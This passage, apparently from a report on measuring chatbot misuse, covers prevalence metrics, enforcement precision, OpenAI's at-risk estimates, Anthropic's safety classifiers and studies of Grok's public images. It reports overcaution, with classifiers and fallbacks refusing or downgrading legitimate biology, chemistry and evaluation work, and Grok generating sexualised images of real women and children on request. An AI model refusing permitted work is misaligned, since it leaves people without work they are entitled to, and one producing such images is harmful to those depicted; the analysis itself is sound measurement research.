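- Violations are common enough to turn up in a sample and similar enough to add together, which is doubtful if a single answer could help someone kill many people.

### From attempt to harm

A bullying comment harms the person who reads it. But when someone asks a chatbot for a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away their passwords, it harms the people who later receive the email rather than the person who asked for it. Those people may never have used the chatbot. Weighting the chatbot's responses by views does not help measure this harm, because a phishing email and a cake recipe each have one viewer.

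Misuse of this kind starts with an attempt, when the user asks for forbidden help. If the model provides it, the attempt becomes an answered request. The user may then use the answer, and that use may harm someone. The company records the requests and answers, but it usually learns about later use and harm only if the police, a victim or another company reports them.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages in a day, 500 of them are requests for forbidden help, and the model answers 20 of those requests. The prevalence of attempts is 0.05% and the prevalence of answered requests is 0.002%, 25 times lower. Both figures are correct, but they change for different reasons. The table adds two other days with the same number of messages.

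| Day | Attempts | Answered | Prevalence of attempts | Prevalence of answered requests | Share of attempts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 500 | 20 | 0.05% | 0.002% | 4% |
| Better safeguards | 500 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.0005% | 1% |
| Ten times as many attempts | 5,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 4% |

The prevalence of attempts alone would not show that a company's safeguards had improved. If the company published only the prevalence of answered requests, the third day would look like a failure of the safeguards, although they worked just as well as before. With both figures, readers can calculate the last column themselves.

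The last column is also roughly what laboratory tests measure, since testers send a model forbidden requests and record how many it answers. But Marsh (2026) points out in *We Need Google Trends for AI* that harmful answers to a set of prompts matter little if nobody would type those prompts, and that prompts that produce a harmful answer 1% of the time could be a high risk if millions of people use them.

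Attempts and answered requests are both hard to count. A user who is refused may rephrase the request four times, turning one intention into five attempts, so a stricter model can raise the count of attempts. Some attempts go unnoticed because the request looks innocent, such as a request for a polite email from a bank. An answer may be incomplete, wrong, or limited to what a search engine would have found, and the company needs a rule for whether each of these counts as forbidden help.

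Answered requests are worth counting even though the harm happens elsewhere, because answering is the last stage the company controls and every later harm from its model depends on an answered request. If the model answers fewer requests for phishing emails and nothing else changes, fewer phishing emails from that model will reach victims. Social-media companies accepted a similar gap between what they measured and the harm when they counted views of posts offering guns for sale.

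This reply supports using answered requests to track one type of misuse on one service over time. It does not show that answered requests are proportional to harm, since one user may delete a phishing email and another may send it to 100,000 people. For some other harms, the original assumption still holds because the user is also the potential victim. For example, a person in a mental health crisis can be harmed by reading a bad answer.

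### Messages, conversations, accounts and people

The denominator also has to be chosen. The next table assumes that the same 1,000,000 messages came from 48,000 people, some with more than one account. It also assumes that a few of the 500 attempts were requests for images, and that the model answered some of these with a total of ten forbidden images.

| Denominator | Total | Number involving misuse | Rate |
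|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
| Conversations | 250,000 | 100 | 0.04% |
| Accounts | 50,000 | 40 | 0.08% |
| People | 48,000 | 12 | 0.025% |
| Generated images | 50,000 | 10 | 0.02% |

Messages are the easiest unit to sample, and the rate per message shows how much of the service's work involves misuse. But that rate falls if ordinary users send more messages, even if misuse stays the same. A conversation corresponds more closely to a single purpose, though conversations can last anywhere from a minute to months.

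Counting people best measures how widespread misuse is, but a company can normally count only accounts. In the table, 12 people use 40 accounts, so the account rate is more than three times the rate for people. The opposite happens when a family or an office shares one account.

Generated images are a suitable unit to count when the harm lies in the image itself. But if the service returns four images per request, each answered request adds four to the count. The image rate in the table also covers only what the model produced, unlike the rates above it, which cover attempts.

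A rate per person also needs a time period. Rutgers University collected a year of ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in the United States. Its report, *State of the Prompt*, found that 7.8% of the conversations involved politics, government or law, but 47% of the people had at least one such conversation during the year. In a typical week, the share of people would have been much smaller, while the share of conversations would have been about the same.

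Different units also make it hard to compare a chatbot with a social network. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics made up 3.3% to 3.9% of conversations in two public collections of chatbot logs, broadly similar to its share of a major Meta feed. The paper presents this only as a comparison of scale, because Meta's figure is based on items shown in a feed and the chatbot figure on conversations that users started. For the same reason, a chatbot with violations in 0.05% of messages can't be assumed to be safer than a network where bullying makes up 0.08% of views.

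### OpenAI's estimates of users at risk

OpenAI has published rates with two denominators for the same service. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives estimates for three groups of users. These estimates don't measure misuse, since telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts breaks no rule, but they are useful here because OpenAI also had to measure something rare in private conversations.

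| What the conversation may indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages with such signs. This is because a user counts after a single such message, while the denominator of the message rate includes all of that user's other messages, on any subject.

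The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in July 2025, and *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 700 million weekly users at about that time. That is about 26 messages per user per week. At OpenAI's rates, about 490,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, in about 260,000 messages a day, an average of three to four such messages per person per week. But OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages is rounded. The unrounded figure could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the average could be anywhere from about two to six.

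This calculation doesn't work for the two figures on suicidal thinking because the message figure uses a broader definition. The user figure covers explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message figure also covers implicit indicators, and suicidal thoughts as well as intent. If OpenAI had applied the broader definition to users, the share of users would have been at least 0.15% and probably higher.

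The choice of a week matters too. With a weekly share of 0.07%, the yearly share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show them every week, to about 3.6%, if different people do each week and the user base stays the same.

OpenAI described these estimates as an initial analysis that could change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed, and cautioned that later figures might not be directly comparable. Because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. The three groups overlap, so adding up the rates would count some people more than once.

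OpenAI also acknowledged that, as with tests for rare diseases, it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It published no margin of error or false positive rate for the estimates. This is a serious gap at such low rates, because a labeller that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if there were no real cases.

The most important missing figure is how often ChatGPT answered these people badly, since a bad answer here is the counterpart of an answered request. OpenAI estimated that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, depending on the subject, but it didn't publish the rate for either model. If 10% of the answers to the 260,000 daily messages had fallen short before, a 65% reduction would leave about 9,100 bad answers a day, compared with about 910 if the old share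 had been 1%.

### Counting Grok's public images

Some AI output does have an audience. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, which xAI owns. Users could ask it there to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that interest surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users had asked it to undress women and children in real photos.

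X could have measured the prevalence of sexualised Grok images over views, but outside groups counted images instead. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. According to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. From these two counts, the Center estimated that Grok posted 3,002,712 sexualised images in total, including 23,338 of children.

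Each image in the sample stands for about 231 images on X. For the 101 images of children in the sample, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √101, or 20 images, so a repeat of the exercise could have found 81 or 121. Scaled up, that is a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images of children on X. The larger estimate of 3 million is much more certain in relative terms, with a margin of about 30,000 either side.

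These ranges cover only sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advises some caution because the Center used an AI tool to classify the images. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) mentions manual review as well. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a spokesperson for the Center described the sample as manually reviewed and representative.

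If people reviewed only the images that the tool had marked, they could remove its false positives, but the total would still leave out any images it had missed. Age is also hard to judge from a picture. If a fifth of the 101 images actually showed young adults, the estimate for children would fall to about 18,700, just below the range for sampling error.

The Center defined sexualised images broadly. The definition included photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations and images of sexual fluids, but also images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach picture would count.

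The Center did not examine the prompts, so it could not separate altered photos of real people from images Grok invented from a text description. It also did not compare the images with original photos or establish whether anyone had consented. MLex's headline nevertheless calls all 3 million images "deepfakes", which normally means fake images of real people. The study supports only the conclusion that about 65% of the images Grok posted publicly on X in those 11 days met the Center's definition. It cannot show what share of users asked for such images, how many requests Grok refused, or what people made in private.

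Two other counts help explain the 65%. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women. Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women, which works out at about 43% of the images, close to Conger and colleagues' 41%. The gap between 41% and 65% may come largely from whom each study counted and how it defined "sexualised", and much less from chance.

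The figures for children differ for a similar reason. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model classified 2% of images as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the Center's 0.5%, but the Center counted only sexualised images.

In a smaller study of requests, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts by people prompting Grok. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters asked for images of real women or minors, without their consent, with clothing removed or added. The study supplies some of the information the Center left out, because a request often shows whether the photo is of a real person. But it counts attempts, and its results don't give a prevalence for all requests to Grok unless the researcher sampled the posts at random.

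X limited image creation to paying users, then announced that nobody could ask its Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where people could still generate sexual content in private. A fall in the number of such images on X would therefore not show that people were making fewer of them.

### Traffic the company cannot sample

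A social network stores its posts and logs their views, so it can sample any view. But an AI company has full access to only part of the traffic its models generate.

An AI company can see its users' private chats even though other users cannot. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported on leaked documents showing that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, including prompts with sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. A company that allows this could also have people read a random sample of chats to measure misuse.

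Users may reasonably object to more people reading their chats, but a company can reduce the intrusion. In a study of ChatGPT use described by Harvard's D3 Institute, software classified the messages and the researchers saw only the categories. For the analysis of jobs and demographics, an outside firm held the data and the researchers could run only approved queries that returned totals. But someone still has to read some of the messages to measure how often the software is wrong, and when misuse is rare, they have to read a great many.

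Business traffic is harder to sample. Some customers have contracts under which the AI company does not keep their prompts and answers, so reviewers cannot read them later. If the contract allows it, the company could have a model label each message as it arrives and then store only the label. This would produce a misuse rate, but nobody could later check the labels against the text or relabel the messages after the rules change.

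Other customers resell access by building the model into their own apps. Requests from thousands of people may then reach the AI company through one business account. The company can still calculate a rate per message, but a rate per user becomes meaningless, and the company may not know what the app's own filters have already blocked. Unauthorised resellers create the same problem and have a reason to hide that they are reselling.

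Models that people download and run on their own computers are entirely out of reach, as Narayanan and Kapoor recognised in their proposal.

A company could reply that its prevalence figure only has to describe its own service. Facebook's figure does not cover other websites either, and nobody thinks it worthless for that reason. This is fair as long as the company states which traffic it sampled. If part of its own traffic is missing, the overall rate is

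overall rate = s × sampled rate + (1 − s) × unsampled rate

where s is the share of traffic that the company can sample. Suppose s is 90% and the sampled rate is 0.01%. If misuse is just as common in the other 10%, the overall rate is also 0.01%. If it is 20 times as common there, at 0.2%, the overall rate is 0.029%, nearly three times the published figure. A larger sample of the visible 90% would not reveal this.

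Misuse could be more or less common in the traffic a company doesn't sample than in the traffic it does. People who plan a crime have a reason to choose a service that nobody monitors, while a bank that uses a model to summarise its own documents probably misuses it very little. A company could help readers judge by publishing the share of its traffic that its sample leaves out, broken down by type of customer. A fall in the measured rate after a wave of bans may also overstate the drop in misuse, since some of the banned users may have moved to a reseller or a downloadable model.

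### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders know even less about the traffic. They can estimate how many people use chatbots from the number of website visitors, as the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* does for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This gives a rough denominator but doesn't show what the visitors asked.

Companies rarely share data on the prompts they receive. For research on elections in three German states in 2024, Marsh and colleagues asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often certain election terms appeared in prompts. Microsoft provided some counts, mostly by month, which rose from between 2,000 and 4,000 prompts per state in August to more than 6,000 in September. The researchers could not see what people had asked about those terms. Marsh now wants companies to offer something like Google Trends, which shows how interest in search terms changes over time. Such a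 tool could at best track misuse attempts that contain telltale words, and it would not show which ones the model answered.

Even public output can be hard to study. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, on AI-generated sexual images. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the Center published its Grok study.

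The main alternative is to collect conversations with users' consent. The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and other institutions, combines seven such datasets. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that it contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025, or 85,633 prompt-response exchanges. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that no independent source exists to corroborate the companies' own reports. Unlike any single company's report, the Observatory covers several companies' models, and outsiders can apply one set of categories to all the conversations.

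The set of contributed conversations is too small to measure rare misuse. If the prevalence of answered requests were 0.002%, as in the earlier example, 85,633 exchanges would contain about two cases. If 0.07% of people showed a particular sign of risk, 5,000 users would include three or four of them. Both calculations assume that the people who contributed their conversations are typical users, which is unlikely.

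WildChat is one of the largest public collections of chatbot conversations. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built it by offering free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and logging the conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), users had to consent twice, and the second notice said plainly that their data might be published or shared. These users were probably also more technically skilled than the average chatbot user.

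The researchers also removed 1.54 million toxic conversations from WildChat's largest release to make the standard public version, which has 3.2 million, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). The public version therefore lacks nearly a third of the original conversations, and they are the ones most relevant to misuse. The same paper reports removing about three-quarters of the English conversations that remained after deduplication because they contained frequently repeated phrases. A rate per conversation in such a collection may largely reflect a few popular prompts.

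Another large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a website where people try out and compare models. As *RAW* (2026) points out, it has no user identifiers, so nobody can calculate a per-user rate from it. WildChat includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address, which allows a rough count of users.

The rate of sensitive content can differ nearly sixfold depending on the source of the conversations. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, used the same AI labeller on English conversations from three collections. Adult and illicit content appeared in 1.8% of conversations in ShareGPT (chats that users chose to share), 4.6% in an earlier WildChat release and 10.4% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These are not misuse rates, because the category includes much that no rule forbids.

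Suh and Chang's results suggest that giving more weight to underrepresented topics, as pollsters do with underrepresented voters, would not be enough to correct for this. They trained software to guess which of two collections a conversation came from using only the user's messages, and it was right 79% to 86% of the time. After they matched the collections by topic, task, type of follow-up and length, it was still right 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

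The measured rate depends on the detector as well as the source. Yan and colleagues gathered 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbots and ran two toxicity detectors on the users' messages. One flagged 4.1% and the other 2.9%. On WildChat, the same detectors had flagged 8.1% and 6.1%. Yan and colleagues argue that shared conversations are more natural because users decided to publish them only afterwards. But that decision also skews the sample, since few people would publish a chat in which they had planned a fraud. Public collections are better suited to testing detectors and definitions on real text than to estimating how common misuse is.

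The Rutgers panel is much larger than the AI Observatory and covers a full year. Its published figures draw on 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults, so it could in principle show what share of people ever attempt a particular kind of misuse, which a weekly figure cannot. Rutgers publishes only totals, so other researchers cannot check the labels against the conversations. The panel also depends on volunteers, and people who use ChatGPT to write phishing emails have little reason to volunteer.

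## Precision: how many enforcement actions are correct

Precision is the share of enforcement actions taken against real violations. It accounts for the harmless posts a company removes and the innocent users it bans, which prevalence leaves out because it measures only the violations that get past enforcement. Meta's precision is about 90%. On an AI service, even a classifier that makes few errors can have a precision of only a few percent for very rare kinds of misuse.

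### How Meta checks its removals

Meta estimates precision by sampling items it has acted on and having reviewers label each one again under its written rules. The estimate is the share they confirm as violations. Some items get more than one reviewer, as in Meta's prevalence samples. A precision of 98% to 99% would mean that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items Meta acted on had broken a rule.

Measuring precision takes a far smaller sample than measuring prevalence because violations are common among enforced items. At a precision of 90%, about 3,500 randomly chosen items give a margin of error of one percentage point, whereas a tight estimate of a prevalence near 0.08% can take more than a million. Relabelling the sample also catches mistakes that nobody appeals.

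Label error also distorts precision less than prevalence. If reviewers misjudge 5% of violations and 5% of harmless items, they will measure a true precision of 90% as 86%, but a true prevalence of 0.1% as about 5%. Meta acknowledges that its labellers make mistakes, but states that these typically do not affect the precision figure. A four-point error would still be large for a figure that has stayed close to 90%. Label error could also make precision look too high. If a reviewer misreads an ironic post as a threat, just as the original system did, the check confirms the mistake.

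Meta first published precision figures for the third quarter of 2025, reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, it reported averages of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram's enforcement may have become more accurate, but the metric covers only "the majority of enforcement actions", and Meta is still expanding that coverage, which could raise the figure by itself.

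A global average can also hide poor results in a small category. If 95% of removals were spam and 93% of those were correct, overall precision would still be about 91% even if half of all other removals were wrong. A quarterly average can likewise hide a short failure. Meta said that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". If precision were normally 90% and false positives doubled for one week of a 13-week quarter, about 18% of that week's removals would be wrong, but precision for the quarter would fall only to 89.3%.

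### One removal in ten, or one post in a thousand

When Meta announced the metric, it described the same mistakes in two ways. It wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both statements can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. For example, if it removes 100 of every 10,000 items and ten of those removals are mistakes, the mistakes make up 0.1% of everything posted and 10% of everything removed.

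The smaller figure is a weak measure of accuracy because it stays low whenever a company removes very little, though it is reassuring for users worried that a future post will be removed by mistake. A platform that deleted 0.09% of posts at random would also wrongly remove less than 0.1% of its content, but its precision would be close to zero.

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in the quarter, or about 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

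### How enforcing less can raise precision

Meta began to publish precision after deciding that it removed too much. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. In January 2025, the company switched off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, and began to require more confidence before removing a post. For less serious violations, it relied more on user reports.

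A higher threshold normally makes removals more accurate, because the platform removes only the posts that the classifier rates most likely to break the rules. It also leaves more violations up. The table shows this for an imaginary platform with 1,000 violating posts. In the last row, the platform keeps the lower threshold but switches off half of its detection at random.

| Policy | Posts removed | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Violations left up |
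|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 200 |
| Higher threshold | 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% | 430 |
| Lower threshold, half the detection | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 600 |

With the higher threshold, mistakes fall by 85% and the number of violations left up more than doubles. In the last row, mistakes fall by half even though the platform is no more accurate.

Meta reported that it had halved the number of enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. Meta also acted on less content across a range of policies. Social Media Today pointed out that fewer mistakes could simply reflect less enforcement. Without US precision figures from before and after the change, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better decisions.

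Meta defends the change partly on free-expression grounds. In a transcript included in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was time to return to the company's roots on free expression. Meta also argues that broad enforcement subjects too many people to frustrating penalties, and that its changes did little harm because prevalence stayed largely the same. There were two exceptions on Facebook. Bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Graphic violence rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

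Publishing prevalence next to precision is the right way to test such a change, because a company that stopped enforcing its rules should see prevalence rise. But site-wide prevalence can miss a change in one country. If the United States supplied a tenth of Facebook's views, a 50% rise in bullying there would lift a site-wide rate of 0.07% to 0.0735%, too little to show in the published range.

Moving an existing classifier's threshold reduces either false positives or false negatives and increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both, as Meta claims its newer AI systems do for adult sexual solicitation.

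### Why precision falls when violations are rare

A classifier's precision depends on its own error rates and on the base rate, which is how common violations really are in the traffic it sees. Let p be the base rate, r the classifier's recall and f its false positive rate. Out of N messages, pN break the rule, and the classifier flags prN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − p)fN of those. Precision is the violating messages it flags divided by everything it flags, and N cancels out:

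precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

If 100 of a million messages ask for a particular kind of dangerous help (an assumed base rate of 1 in 10,000), a classifier with 95% recall flags 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.38%, it also flags about 3,800 harmless messages, so its precision is 95 ÷ 3,895, or about 2.4%. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless messages and its precision is about 16%. In the next table, recall stays at 95% and the base rate varies.

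| Base rate | Precision at f = 0.38% | Precision at f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% | 1.9% |

The classifier performs equally well in every row of a column, wrongly flagging the same share of harmless messages. But real violations become rarer from row to row, so a smaller share of its flags are correct. OpenAI was referring to the same problem when it compared finding users at risk with testing for rare diseases.

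Better recall barely improves precision. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false positive rate of 0.05%, a classifier that caught every violation would have a precision of 16.7% instead of 16%. To reach 90% precision, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 90,000.

For the same reason, precision can be much higher on a test set than in real use. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to work with toxin sequences and benign biological sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the benign sequences. In a test set with equal numbers of each, about 92% of its refusals would concern toxins. If only one sequence in 10,000 were a toxin, about 0.1% of its refusals would.

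### What Anthropic's refusal rates measure

The two false positive rates in the table resemble figures Anthropic has published for its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop its Claude models from giving out dangerous information about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a version for chemical weapons on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, in a "shadow deployment", meaning that its decisions did not affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

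Neither number is a precision figure, because neither shows how many of the refusals were right. A refusal rate is a share of all traffic, while precision is a share of the refusals. The two are linked by

precision = pr ÷ refusal rate

The same refusal rate can correspond to very different levels of precision, depending on how common misuse is. If the refusal rate is 0.05% and recall is 95%, precision is 19% when misuse makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, 1.9% when it makes up 1 in 100,000, and 95% when it makes up 1 in 2,000.

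A false positive rate covers only harmless messages, while these refusal rates on ordinary traffic also include any misuse that the classifier stopped correctly. At the assumed base rate, correct refusals could account for at most 0.01 points of the 0.38-point rise, but almost a fifth of the 0.05% rate. The false positive rate in the second case would then be about 0.04%, which is why the precision here is 19% rather than the 16% in the table.

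Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused. The paper's definition is probably the correct one, because measuring the rate on harmless queries alone would have required someone to identify them in a month of traffic first.

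The 2025 figure has two further limitations. It measures only the increase over the model's existing refusals, so it leaves out any of those that were wrong. It is also based on very few conversations, and Anthropic's web page about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the increase was not statistically significant.

The 87% drop in Anthropic's summary, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares an older system's share of conversations with a newer system's share of queries. A long conversation gives a classifier many more chances to flag something wrongly than a single query does. The systems enforced different rules too, since the newer one also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third.

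An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused most often. Most people never ask a chatbot about chemistry, so a classifier for chemical weapons should rarely block them. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry-related questions than on Claude.ai traffic as a whole. A chemistry student could therefore be wrongly refused more often than the overall rate suggests.

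Even a careful count of refusals would not show what the refused people wanted. *BioFirewall* describes a refusal as a policy response that correlates with hazard, not a finding of hazard. In that study, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only one sequence, which was benign, and its stated reason was that the sequence contained invalid codes.

Anthropic could estimate the precision of its refusals fairly cheaply by having specialists check a random sample of refused queries, as Meta does with removed posts. If the true precision were 19%, checking 500 refusals would estimate it to within about 3.5 percentage points. The specialists would need a clear rule for dual-use questions, which could help with either research or a weapon, and would often have to guess the user's purpose from the text.

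### Checking a flag before acting on it

A company's enforcement actions can be more precise than its classifier, because a flag can lead to a second check instead of a penalty.

The newer Anthropic system works in two stages. A detector that uses very little compute screens every exchange by monitoring the model's internal activity as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system bases its decision on both scores. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would end in refusal. If nearly all of the assumed 100 violations were among those 55,000, violations would make up about 0.18% of the traffic reaching the second classifier, compared with 0.01% of all traffic. The second classifier could wrongly refuse about 0.7% of the harmless exchanges it received, and the overall refusal rate would be 0.05%.

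The second stage helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the internal detector and the separate classifier made a better pair than two separate classifiers, because their scores agreed less closely. A cascade also misses every violation that the first stage doesn't pass on. If each stage catches 97.5% of the violations it receives, the two together catch about 95%.

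Meta has adopted a similar step. Tech Policy Press reported in January 2025 that the company was using language models to get a second opinion on some content before acting on it.

For a ban, a person can do the second check. In the earlier example, 95 of the 595 flags were correct. A reviewer who recognises 95% of violations and clears 95% of harmless messages would confirm about 90 of those violations and mistake 25 harmless messages for violations, which raises precision from 16% to 78%. If a second reviewer with the same error rates also had to agree, and their mistakes were independent, precision would reach about 99%, but the company would act on only 86 of the original 100 violations.

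Checking every flag by hand would take a large staff. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At 595 flags per million messages, that would be about 1.5 million flags a day. If each reviewer handled 500 a day, checking them all would take more than 3,000 reviewers for a single type of misuse. A large service therefore has to choose which flags people see, for example by starting with accounts that have several flags.

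Repeated flags are useful evidence, but weaker than they seem, because false flags cluster on certain users. A person who sends 26 harmless messages a week, about the average for ChatGPT users at that time, would collect an average of 0.68 false flags a year at a false positive rate of 0.05%. If these fell on users at random, about half of all users would have at least one within a year, so banning people after a single flag would be unreasonable, while three flags on one account would be far more suspicious. In practice, a toxicologist may collect three in an afternoon, all for the same harmless reason, and an automatic ban after three flags would affect such people first.

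A company can also choose a milder action when it is unsure. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. An older, less capable model answers flagged requests in its place (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch, it used fallbacks for almost all biology questions and accepted a large number of false positives, because its own tests had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

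A milder action still disrupts users' work when it happens often. Some users reported sessions that stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted biology, retrained the classifier on them, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company also verified that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research.

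The 85% figure measures the drop in the number of fallbacks, not a gain in precision, though precision probably rose too. If five of every 1,000 fallbacks had stopped real misuse and all five still occurred after the change, precision would have risen from 0.5% to 3.3% (five of 150). If the change had also cut correct fallbacks by 85%, precision would have stayed at 0.5%.

The rewritten rules also complicate comparisons over time. If the old rules restricted questions about blood tests, a fallback on such a question was correct then but would be a mistake now. Under very broad rules, a classifier can have high precision even though nearly everyone it stops has a harmless purpose. A company that reports precision for an AI service should therefore specify whether "correct" means that the message fell under the rule or that the user was attempting misuse.

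### What a wrong flag costs

How much precision is enough depends on what follows the flag. Let B be the benefit of acting against a real violation and C the cost of acting against an innocent person. Acting on flags does more good than harm on balance when precision is above

C ÷ (B + C)

The ratios in this table are illustrative, but they show how far the requirement can move.

| Action | Cost of a wrong action compared with the benefit of a right one | Precision needed |
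|---|---|---|
| Refusing an answer on a very dangerous subject | 1/99 | 1% |
| Removing a post | 1 | 50% |
| Banning an account | 4 times | 80% |
| Referring a person to the police | 19 times | 95% |

By this test, a classifier with a precision of 2.4% could be good enough to justify refusing answers about chemical weapons but far too imprecise to justify bans. The test applies to the weakest flags a company acts on as well as to the average, because a batch with good overall precision can include a group of flags that are almost all mistakes.

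Wrongly removing a post silences the person who wrote it and prevents others from reading it. Meta can restore the post, but by then the news it was about may be old. People who earn a living on the platform also lose income when they lose their audience.

A wrong refusal usually delays one person by a few minutes, who can then rephrase the question or use another service. The harm is greater for people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as security researchers and biologists, and for anyone whose agent stops halfway through a long task. Wrong refusals can also affect people outside the conversation. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

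False positives also hurt companies. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. Axios also reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after an update. This commercial pressure pushes a company to reduce false positives, whereas the victims of missed misuse are often not its customers and have less influence.

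A wrongful ban takes away everything the person did with the account, including work unrelated to the flagged message. When the account belongs to a business that has built the model into its own app, thousands of people may lose the service because of one customer. Meta's precision metric, the most developed public figure, covers content but not account closures. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, has agreed to examine how it disables accounts.

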